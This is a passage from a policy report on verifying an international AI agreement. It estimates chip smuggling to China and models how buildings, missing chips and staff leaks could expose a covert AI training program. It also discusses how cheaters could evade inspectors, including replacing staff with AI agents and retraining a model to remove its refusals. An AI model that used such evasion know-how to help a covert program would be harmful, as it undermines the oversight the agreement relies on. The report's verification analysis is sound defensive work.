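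These figures are about a year old. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the stock growing by a factor of 3.3 per year. If sales kept to that trend, the total passed 50 million H100e in autumn 2026, and an unexplained 5% would now be more than 2.5 million H100e.

### Smuggling to China as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Several groups have tried to estimate how many, and their attempts are the best real-world test of whether outsiders can count chips that somebody wants to hide.

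An early attempt to estimate chip smuggling was *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its analysts searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They also combined press reports with a model of two smuggling routes: small purchases through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies that served as fronts. Their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

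Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate so far of the AI chips diverted to China. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The paper bases this total on two estimates of the same flow, one where chips leave legitimate trade and one where they reach buyers in China.

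For the export end, they listed the publicly alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100e. They then made two corrections:

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

The first correction lowers the figure, because some allegations are false and some shipments never arrived. The second raises it, because many smugglers are never caught. The share of smuggling that is discovered is unknown, so the researchers assumed it was about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same study gives 60% as the upper figure). Lowering this share from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight if everything else is held fixed. The export-side estimate had a median of 530,000 H100e.

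For the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and in the model a dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After the researchers adjusted for buyers who bypass dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

The two estimates agree well, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same news stories supply evidence for both. The combined interval may also be too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000), which the researchers attribute to averaging random draws from the two. Averaging reduces error if the estimates are wrong for unrelated reasons, but not if they share a mistake.

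| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the three estimates are not independent. The last two differ largely because Epoch AI assumes that B200s and other recent models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, made up a larger share of the smuggled chips.

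### What came to light, and where the chips went

The alleged cases cover about 43% of Epoch AI's median estimate, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that share. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. Prosecutors state in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, and Epoch AI infers from other passages that they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. These charges remain largely unproven in court.

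The other large case involves a single company, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves some 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, unaccounted for. The shortage doesn't show whether the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

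Smaller cases show that a single inspection can prove little. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the servers were properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 among the diverted chips. To confirm that chips stay where they were installed, inspectors have to return or leave a camera on site.

Trade and purchasing records show more about routes and buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and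 the defense industry.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate intelligence company WireScreen, examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, banned from sale to China in 2022, appears in 177 of these and the H100 in 58. Some of the records predate the ban, so the totals do not measure smuggling. The records show that military buyers kept asking for American chips after each new round of controls, and that 374 firms were involved in supplying them.

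These records cover very few chips. The 50 shipments C4ADS found were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. The records are most useful for identifying suppliers that investigators could follow up.

The current holders of most of the smuggled chips are unknown outside China. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese market is based on dealers and sales, not final users, so it is unclear whether the chips are in a few large clusters or in thousands of offices and laboratories. ChinaTalk doubts how useful many of them would be in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service the machines. A covert program would also lack this support.

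### What a treaty would change

The discouraging reading of this record is that smuggling could supply a covert program too large to hide at a single site, given the physical evidence it would leave. The United States tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and several hundred thousand probably got in. At Epoch AI's median estimate, a developer who obtained even 15% of the smuggled compute would have about 100,000 H100e.

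Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security enforced the controls weakly. Its total budget in 2025 was $191 million. CNAS calculates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases, around $140 million, were more than double what the agency spent on enforcing export controls in a year. Chip makers did not have to report where their products went after the first sale. Selling restricted chips was legal inside China, so dealers could advertise. Under a treaty that included China, these dealers would be breaking Chinese law, every chip would have a registered owner, and inspectors could visit a company like Megaspeed as soon as its records showed a discrepancy.

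Even without those powers, outsiders arrived at a usable estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The range is wide, but it rules out both a trivial leak and the loss of a large part of world production. No one knows the true total, so the estimates remain untested. They also change a lot with each discovery. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

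A state's covert program might also be harder to measure than the trade these researchers studied. Much of what they know comes from dealers who talked to strangers, including reporters, because they needed customers. A government buying chips for its own secret use would not need to advertise and could deal with a few trusted suppliers. Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists have much more trouble learning about such schemes.

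Delay is another weakness. American authorities had put Supermicro's shipments to the front company on hold long before the indictment made the case public. Epoch AI thinks that catching a repeat offender is easier than stopping each shipment, and that one arrest can expose years of earlier sales. Even late exposure helps inspectors, because chips that left the records in 2025 are still worth looking for in 2028. But a developer who needs the chips for only a year may have finished training by then.

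On balance, the smuggling record suggests that a treaty could measure how much computing was missing to within a factor of a few, and could probably make that amount much smaller than it has been. Accounting alone is less likely to find the chips. From a shortage of 50,000, inspectors would learn that chips were missing and which company to question, but to locate them they would still need an informant or the building searches described earlier.

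Accounting also can't detect covert training on chips whose locations are known, such as rented chips in a declared data center, because none would be missing. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e in other countries, far more than they have smuggled. To detect covert training on such chips, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

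### Before, during and after an agreement

A government could most easily build a hidden stock of chips before an agreement begins, when buying them is legal and inspectors have no register of existing chips to consult. If it expected to sign, it could order more than it needed and put some aside. Negotiations on a treaty this important would probably last many months, long enough to place orders.

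Production records limit what a government could gain by buying chips before the agreement. The records cover those earlier years, so the chips would still appear in the count of what was made, and inspectors could ask what had become of them. Fast growth helps inspectors because most sales are recent. If the stock of AI computing grows 3.3-fold each year, about 70% of all the AI computing sold up to any given date was sold in the previous twelve months, so the invoices are recent and the staff who handled them still work there. The method is weakest where the maker and the buyer answer to the same government. Huawei, for example, sells almost entirely within China, so foreign inspectors would depend on Chinese records to reconstruct its sales.

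The second opportunity comes when owners declare their stocks. Millions of H100e would be in warehouses and on trucks on the day the agreement took effect, and any owner could leave chips off its declaration. If inspectors located 98.5% of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project's planners expect, they would still miss about 300,000 H100e of the end-2025 stock. Governments could shrink this gap by asking chip makers and cloud companies for serial numbers and delivery addresses well before the agreement starts. CNAS has proposed a similar measure for export controls, under which companies would notify the American government of each export and change of owner.

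Once the register is complete, a cheat has far fewer options. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible with today's supply chain to track new chips from the factory to a monitored data center. Governments could halt production as a last resort, because there are so few plants to close. Thieves might still take chips in transit, but a theft from a tracked shipment would be noticed within days. Hidden facilities would then have to rely on chips collected earlier.

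The value of an early stockpile depends on the type of agreement. In a managed slowdown, factories keep making better chips for developers who obey the rules, so a stockpile that was 2% of the world's computing power on the first day might be well under 1% a year later. In a full halt, production may stop, and the stockpile would then keep its share. But AI chips generally wear out after several years, and a covert program could not order replacements. If a halt lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might have to, the original chips would probably fail long before it ended.

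### A secret chip factory

A government that could not obtain enough chips might try to make its own. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no one could secretly make the most advanced AI chips today, because the factories are too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that tracking key equipment, such as ASML's EUV machines, could probably prevent covert production for years.

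A chip factory is much harder to hide than a data center that uses its chips. A data center needs electricity, cooling and a delivery of finished machines, and can then run with few visitors. A factory needs hundreds of specialized tools from a few suppliers, a continuous flow of ultrapure chemicals and spare parts, and a large workforce with rare skills. Because the factory produces only processors, the operator would also have to obtain high-bandwidth memory and package the two together, which means hiding two more plants or diverting parts from the few firms that supply them.

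Some AI chips can be made without EUV machines. Huawei's Chinese supplier, SMIC, makes AI processors with older lithography tools because ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China. According to figures used by ChinaTalk, Huawei's two main AI chips had added about 700,000 H100e to China's stock. Inspectors would therefore also have to track the older tools, and many more of these than EUV machines are already in use around the world.

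For a country that already has a chip industry, underreporting the output of a declared factory would be simpler and cheaper than building a secret one. Inspectors at the plant could count silicon wafers going in and chips coming out, and compare the counts with deliveries of memory. This comparison is most reliable while the memory comes from foreign firms, and will become less reliable as Chinese companies learn to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity, because a single government could then falsify both the chip and memory records.

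Secret chip production also gets easier if dangerous AI requires less computing, because a smaller or less advanced factory could then supply a useful number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would no longer be able to detect small data centers well before this became a problem, since a factory would still be larger than the data center it supplied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that highly capable AI might help someone find another way to make chips, which could make these forecasts wrong.

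## People: staffing, informants and the record of secret weapons programs

A covert program of any size needs staff, and they can reveal it. An electrician could expose a program even if inspectors could not trace its chips and its building looked like a supermarket. Insiders have often settled questions about secret weapons programs that satellite photographs could not.

### Who a program needs

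The number of researchers on a project depends more on its goal than on its number of chips. Meta's first Llama model, released in 2023, had 14 authors and trained on 2,048 older chips, equal to about 650 H100e. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a much stronger model, on about 2,000 H100e in 2024 and listed roughly 200 contributors, including data labelers and business staff. Both teams also drew on colleagues and published research, so a group working alone might need more people.

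Keeping one technician or guard on duty day and night takes about five employees, allowing for 40-hour weeks, holidays and illness. A 10-megawatt site that always has two technicians and two guards on duty therefore employs about 20 technicians and guards. Construction also requires temporary workers, at about five person-years of labor per megawatt, the figure CSIS uses.

The estimates in this table are rough. The row for managers, officials and suppliers is a guess.

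| | 100 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 5 to 15 | 15 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 200 to 500 |
| Technicians and guards | 1 to 5 | 10 to 15 | 20 to 50 | 100 to 200 |
| Managers, officials and suppliers who know its purpose | 2 to 10 | 5 to 20 | 20 to 50 | 50 to 200 |
| Total, excluding builders | about 20 | about 60 | about 200 | about 600 |
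| Builders, in person-years | less than 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The largest program has a thousand times as many chips as the smallest, but only about thirty times as many staff. A developer who cuts a program to a tenth of its size makes the building much harder to find, but removes only about two-thirds of the people who could reveal the program.

Some of these people could work without knowing what they were part of, as most of the Manhattan Project's workers did. A cover story would be harder to maintain under an agreement that registers every AI chip, because a room full of unregistered chips would be suspicious even to a technician who didn't know what they were computing.

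### The traces that researchers leave

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this meant the Americans were working on a bomb.

A similar search for missing AI researchers would cover a fairly small group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. One of its researchers guesses that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. A program that hired 200 of the 5,000 would take one in 25, and their former colleagues would probably wonder where they had gone.

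When researchers stop publishing, it is weaker evidence of a secret program today than it once was, because the leading companies already keep much of their research private. A halt to AI training would also put thousands of researchers out of work at once, and most of those who disappeared from the field would have taken other jobs. Inspectors would learn more by asking where particular people now work and who pays them. A government could evade this check by spending years before an agreement training its own team of people whom foreign experts had never met.

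Recruitment increases the risk of detection because people who turn down an offer still know about it. The number of people who know something may therefore be much larger than the staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that investigators could pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to join a covert program, or chip owners willing to supply one. Such stings would also make both honest and dishonest candidates wary of real offers.

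Secrecy also makes the job less attractive. At Los Alamos, the laboratory where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, families lived behind fences and the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world. The policy researcher Dean Ball predicts in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Under a halt, though, no startup could legally offer frontier work, and a covert program might be the only employer offering it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects prison sentences and social stigma to outweigh the appeal of that work for most people. It gives an informal and admittedly speculative estimate that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

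### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance p of exposing the program in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone keeps quiet for T years is (1 − p)^(N × T), so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T).

A program with 200 people that runs for three years accumulates 600 person-years. If the chance of a leak per person-year, p, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. Doubling either the staff or the duration raises that chance to about 70%.

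Estimating p is the hard part. The best-known attempt is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, in which the physicist Grimes (2016) set out to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would require too many people to keep quiet. Grimes used three exposed scandals: the mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. For each, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. The resulting values of p range from about one in 245,000 to one in 4,100 per year.

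The next table applies these two values, and the one in a thousand from the example, to programs that last three years.

| Staff | p = 1 in 245,000 | p = 1 in 4,100 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 60 | 0.07% | 4.3% | 16% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 14% | 45% |
| 600 | 0.7% | 36% | 83% |

At the lowest value, leaks hardly constrain a covert program. Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and the largest program in the table is much smaller than that. At the highest value, a program of 600 people would face a serious risk of exposure.

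In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out an error in the paper's equations for groups whose size changes. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell, which is impossible. Grimes fixed the equations in a *Correction* (2016) and used the new version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The results for groups of constant size didn't change.

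The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Another reader objected that three cases cannot support a general value of p when one estimate is more than 50 times the other two. Each estimate also depends on who counts as a conspirator. Grimes deliberately counted all 30,000 NSA employees because a higher number gives a lower p. If only 1,000 of them knew about the surveillance, p would be 30 times higher. The Tuskegee study is a strange example of a secret, because its doctors published results in medical journals for decades.

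Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises a deeper objection, drawn partly from the philosopher David Coady, that nobody can list the secrets people have kept successfully, so nobody knows what fraction of all secrets come out. Grimes admits that using only exposed cases could make p too high, but expects the cautious headcounts to more than offset this. Hagen also notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. This applies to covert training, which a developer may need to hide for only a year or two.

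Leaks don't always convince people. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that did not persuade most experts. But under an AI agreement with inspections, a tip would only have to be credible enough to justify one.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk. In practice the risk is probably concentrated in a few people who are frightened, angry or short of money. A careful employer tries to screen them out, but it can't screen for people who will later change their minds. Scher and colleagues suggest that people inside a covert program may come to fear the AI they are building, which would give them a reason to report the program that people involved in an ordinary scandal don't have.

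### Rewards, protection and interviews

Verification proposals are meant to raise p. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists whistleblowers first among its methods for finding covert projects, and uses the American program that rewards people who report securities fraud as a model. That program pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money, because a government caught cheating might never pay a fine. The paper also proposes anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families.

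The physicist Joseph Rotblat promoted this idea for nuclear disarmament in the 1990s, calling it "societal verification." As the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* describes it, each country would make it a crime to take part in a violation, require citizens to report violations to an international body, and guarantee immunity to anyone who reported one. A government planning to cheat could vet its staff but could not be certain they would stay loyal.

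Interviews would let inspectors approach people who do not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would extend such interviews to AI researchers and to officials likely to know of a covert project. It also suggests polygraphs because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, although scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Larsen wants faster work on better lie detectors, but only if it is done in the open, so that no single government can capture the technology.

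*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of its six layers of verification. These three need little new technology and could be ready first. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

An authoritarian state can weaken all of these methods. It can monitor communications, refuse exit visas and punish the relatives of anyone who defects. A reward is worth little to someone who cannot leave the country to spend it. Interviews also become less informative. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists would speak only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. Foreign governments took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but Iraq no longer had an active program.

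Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government cited his claim in its case for the 2003 invasion. Large rewards would attract more false reports. Inspectors can check a claim about a particular building fairly quickly, but a claim about trucks or an unnamed site could occupy them for months. Even so, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and also flood the world with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important.

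### The record of secret weapons programs

Each date range in this table starts roughly when secret work began, or when construction began for a single site, and ends when outsiders learned enough to expose it.

| Program | People | Time hidden | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | nearly 129,000 at its peak | 3 years (1942 to 1945) from Germany and Japan | Soviet spies worked inside it |
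| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 or more | about 16 years (1973 to 1989) | a defector described it |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | several thousand | about 9 years (1982 to 1991) | a defector and postwar inspections |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | no reliable public figure | about 2 years (2000 to 2002) | an exile group announced it |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | no reliable public figure | about 3 years (2006 to 2009) | Western intelligence agencies |
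| Syrian reactor | no reliable public figure | about 6 years (2001 to 2007) | photographs from inside |
| South African nuclear bombs | a few hundred | more than 10 years (to 1993) | the president announced them |

Germany and Japan never learned the scale of the Manhattan Project, the usual example of a huge secret that held, but the Soviet Union had several sources inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. A program can therefore stay hidden from the public and from one enemy while another government reads its documents. Secrecy also mattered only until the bomb was ready. Days after Hiroshima, the American government published an account of the project, the Smyth Report, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes as a general guide for later Soviet engineers.

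The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest parallel to a government cheating on an AI agreement. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty had no inspectors to check this claim. Western governments understood the size of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

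For 30,000 people and 16 years, Grimes's method gives a p of about one in 700,000, lower than for any of the American scandals. Many of the 30,000 probably did not know the full purpose of their work, so the true figure for those who did would be higher. Still, the estimate suggests that a police state can keep a very large secret for longer than the American cases would predict.

Iraq hid some of its enrichment work at the Tuwaitha research center, in buildings near the declared ones that international inspectors were checking. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a defector described the enrichment equipment to the Americans. Inspectors with new powers then photographed trucks carrying it away, and Iraq admitted the program within weeks.

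Iran's centrifuge work began in the mid-1980s, long before outsiders could identify a plant. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile named Natanz, where workers were building halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, and commercial satellite images soon helped confirm the site. The plant at Fordow was much smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in tunnels under a mountain. American officials said they had followed it for several years before the United States, Britain and France announced it in September 2009. Iran had told inspectors about it a few days earlier, apparently after learning that it had been discovered.

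American satellites had photographed a building in Syria, but analysts could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained pictures taken inside, which showed a reactor under construction, and bombed the building that September. Analysts could similarly see a covert data center in satellite images without being able to tell what it was for.

Secret weapons programs were slow to be discovered, and the last five years or so before discovery were often the important ones. The Soviet, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian cases, which all involved breaches of agreements, included five discoveries in about 36 combined years of hiding, or roughly one every seven years. At that rate, a covert AI program that needed two years would face about a one in four chance of exposure.

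That figure probably overstates how often secret programs came to light, because it leaves out any that nobody found. South Africa shows that such programs can exist. It built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and began dismantling them in 1990. Other governments had strong suspicions, but the details became public only when President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993. Inspectors then used production records, interviews and a list of the people involved to confirm the account to within about 5% of the enriched uranium, which they could do because the government had decided to cooperate.

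Secrets outside weapons production have lasted even longer. About 9,000 people worked for Britain's wartime codebreaking organization at Bletchley Park by 1945, and the public learned of its main achievement only in 1974. However, one of the staff passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Nobody can calculate how many programs remain unknown, but investigators can sometimes check for them after a government collapses. In Iraq, investigators gained access to archives and former staff after 2003 and found no large nuclear program that earlier inspections had missed.

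### How well the comparison fits AI

In some ways, AI training should be easier to hide than a weapons program. It needs no uranium and emits no radiation, and a program of 200 people is much smaller than most of those in the table. An AI program may also finish sooner, leaving less time for anyone to defect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

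A covert AI training program is harder to hide than a nuclear arsenal because it has to run thousands of scarce chips and draw power continuously. The National Academies calculate that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, with little maintenance and few visitors. At least until training ends, the program resembles a secret enrichment plant more than a secret stockpile. The finished model fits on a few storage drives, which are easier to hide than a bomb.

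The motives may also differ. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that lessons from arms control apply to verification methods but not necessarily to strategy. Some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. A race for a lasting AI monopoly might offer no such basis for restraint.

### AI agents in place of researchers

AI agents that do research could replace many of the people most likely to attract attention, because AI systems don't change employers, attend conferences or defect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judged in June 2026 that human researchers were still important, but that AI systems would probably do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

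Suppose AI agents replaced nine in ten researchers at a program with 10,000 H100e. The staff would fall from about 200 to about 90, because the program would still need people to buy chips, repair machines and guard the site. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak over three years would drop from 45% to 24%. The remaining staff could also be less specialized, so a list of the world's top 500 researchers would no longer help investigators much.

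Running the agents would take chips away from training. A program could instead rent access to agents from a legal provider, but the provider might notice what the agents were doing. Inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, although this helps only with systems they know about. For that reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes measures to stop AI systems that can do AI research from being developed or spreading.

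Developers might also build AI systems that refuse to help break an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that a few years of work would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A covert program would look for a model that does not refuse, or download a model's weights and retrain it to comply.

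## How the detection risks combine into a size limit

The chance of discovering a covert program depends on all its signatures together and on how long it lasts, because it has to escape every kind of search the whole time it runs. Even if satellite analysts overlook the building, the chips inside are still absent from an official register, and the technicians who repair them can still reveal the program.

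### Adding up the rates

A simple model gives each signature a detection rate, the chance per unit of time that it exposes a program nobody has yet found. The rates are h₁ for the building and its power supply, h₂ for missing chips and h₃ for people. Each rises with S, the size of the program.

If a single rate h stays constant, the chance that the program is still hidden after T years is exp(−T × h), where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. If the signatures are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of three such terms, and multiplying them adds the rates together:

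chance of detection within T years = 1 − exp(−T × [h₁(S) + h₂(S) + h₃(S)])

A total detection rate of 0.7 per year gives a 50% chance of discovery within one year, not 70%, because a program can be discovered only once.

Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Yearly detection rate (illustrative) | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
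| Building, heat and power | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Missing chips | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Staff | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average time before discovery | 20 years | 5 years | 17 months |
| Chance of detection within three years | 14% | 45% | 88% |

The staff row is based on the assumptions that each person has about a one in 6,000 chance of exposing the program in any year, a little below the highest value that Grimes derived from past scandals, and that staff numbers triple when the number of chips grows tenfold. The totals are roughly similar to the rate for secret weapons programs that broke agreements, which was one discovery for every seven years of hiding, or 0.14 per year.

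A developer who will accept a 50% chance of discovery over three years can tolerate a total detection rate of 0.23 per year, slightly more than the rate at 100,000 H100e. If the rate follows a straight line on logarithmic scales between the sizes in the table, the size limit is about 130,000 H100e.

A change in the detection rates produces a proportionally larger change in the size limit. If every rate in the table were twice as high, the limit would fall to about 40,000 H100e. If every rate were half as high, it would rise to about 470,000 H100e, roughly twelve times as much. The historical record is too limited to estimate the rates even to within a factor of two, so any single figure for the size limit is a rough guess.

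### Duration, penalty and prize

How much risk a developer accepts depends on what it could win and lose. A government that would lose four times as much as it hopes to gain, for example, should accept a risk of up to 25%. With the same illustrative rates, the size limits are:

| Length of program | Discovery costs 10 times the prize (accepts 10%) | 4 times the prize (accepts 25%) | Twice the prize (accepts 50%) |
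|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34,000 H100e | 195,000 H100e | 980,000 H100e |
| 3 years | 5,600 H100e | 30,000 H100e | 130,000 H100e |
| 10 years | 750 H100e | 4,000 H100e | 17,000 H100e |

The entries below 10,000 H100e are even rougher than the others because they extend the curve past the smallest size in the first table. The top row is unrealistic for large programs because time is counted from when a developer begins to divert chips or clear land, not from when training starts, and construction alone could take more than a year.

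In the right-hand column, a one-year program gets 980,000 H100e-years of computing at a 50% risk of detection, a three-year program about 390,000, and a ten-year program only about 170,000. A developer gets more computing for the same risk by running a large program briefly than a small one for a long time, because a tenfold increase in size raises the detection rate only about fourfold. The speed of detection therefore matters as much to enforcers as its eventual likelihood. If the detection rate rose faster than size, a small, long program would get more computing than a large, brief one. The evidence on staff suggests that the rate rises slowly with size, while the jump in visibility at around 10 megawatts suggests that the rise is steep in places.

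These limits assume that the developer keeps the prize even if somebody discovers the program. If discovery also takes away the prize, a developer facing a loss twice the size of the prize should accept a detection risk of at most one in three, and the three-year limit drops from 130,000 to about 52,000 H100e. Early discovery would probably take away the prize because inspectors could seize the chips, but discovery after training might not, since copies of the finished model could survive.

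The benefit of a covert program may also grow with its size, so the risk of detection can deter small programs but not large ones. Suppose the benefit is 10% of the loss from discovery for a program of 10,000 H100e, 30% for one of 100,000 and 95% for one of 1 million. The chances of detection over three years are 14%, 45% and 88%, so the expected loss exceeds the benefit for the two smaller programs but not for the largest. In this example, making the loss from discovery 10% larger would be enough to deter the largest program too.

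### Linked risks and changing rates

The formula treats the signatures as independent, but they may not be. A state with an excellent security service will probably be good at hiding buildings, diverting chips and silencing staff, while a careless one may be bad at all three. Inspectors don't know in advance which kind they face. Suppose a program of 100,000 H100e is equally likely to be well hidden, with a total detection rate of 0.02 per year, or badly hidden, with a rate of 0.38. The average rate is 0.2, but the chance of detection within three years is 37%, compared with 45% if the rate were certain to be 0.2. Within ten years it is 58% instead of 86%.

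The difference grows because inspectors find badly hidden programs early and well-hidden ones remain. Inspectors who keep searching in the same way then find very little. In this example, a program that has stayed hidden for three years has about a 75% chance of being well hidden. A long period without discoveries is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the simple formula suggests, unless inspectors keep adding new methods.

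Links between the signatures can also help inspectors. When a chip count comes up short, investigators know there may be a hidden program and roughly how large it would be, so they can justify spending more on images and informants. An unexplained cooling plant and a vague tip may each be too weak to act on, but together they could be enough for an inspection. If clues often combine like this, the true detection rate is higher than the sum of the separate rates.

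The detection rates also change over time. Construction, chip purchases and recruitment happen mostly at the beginning, so a program's risk of detection may be highest before it trains anything. If gathering the chips carried a one-time 20% chance of exposure, the developer in the main example could accept less risk over the next three years, and its limit would fall from 130,000 to about 67,000 H100e. A state that already had the chips and the building when the talks began would avoid much of this early risk.

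### From suspicion to proof

Real inspectors spend most of their time with evidence that may or may not indicate a violation, but the simple model treats a program as either hidden or found.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that another country has a covert program. Its detection methods raise an alarm in 50% of years if the program exists and in 10% of years if it doesn't. After one alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is only 21%. A second alarm from an independent source raises it to 57%, which would justify demanding an inspection, but few governments would bomb a building on those odds.

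The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley points out, both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, rather than technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

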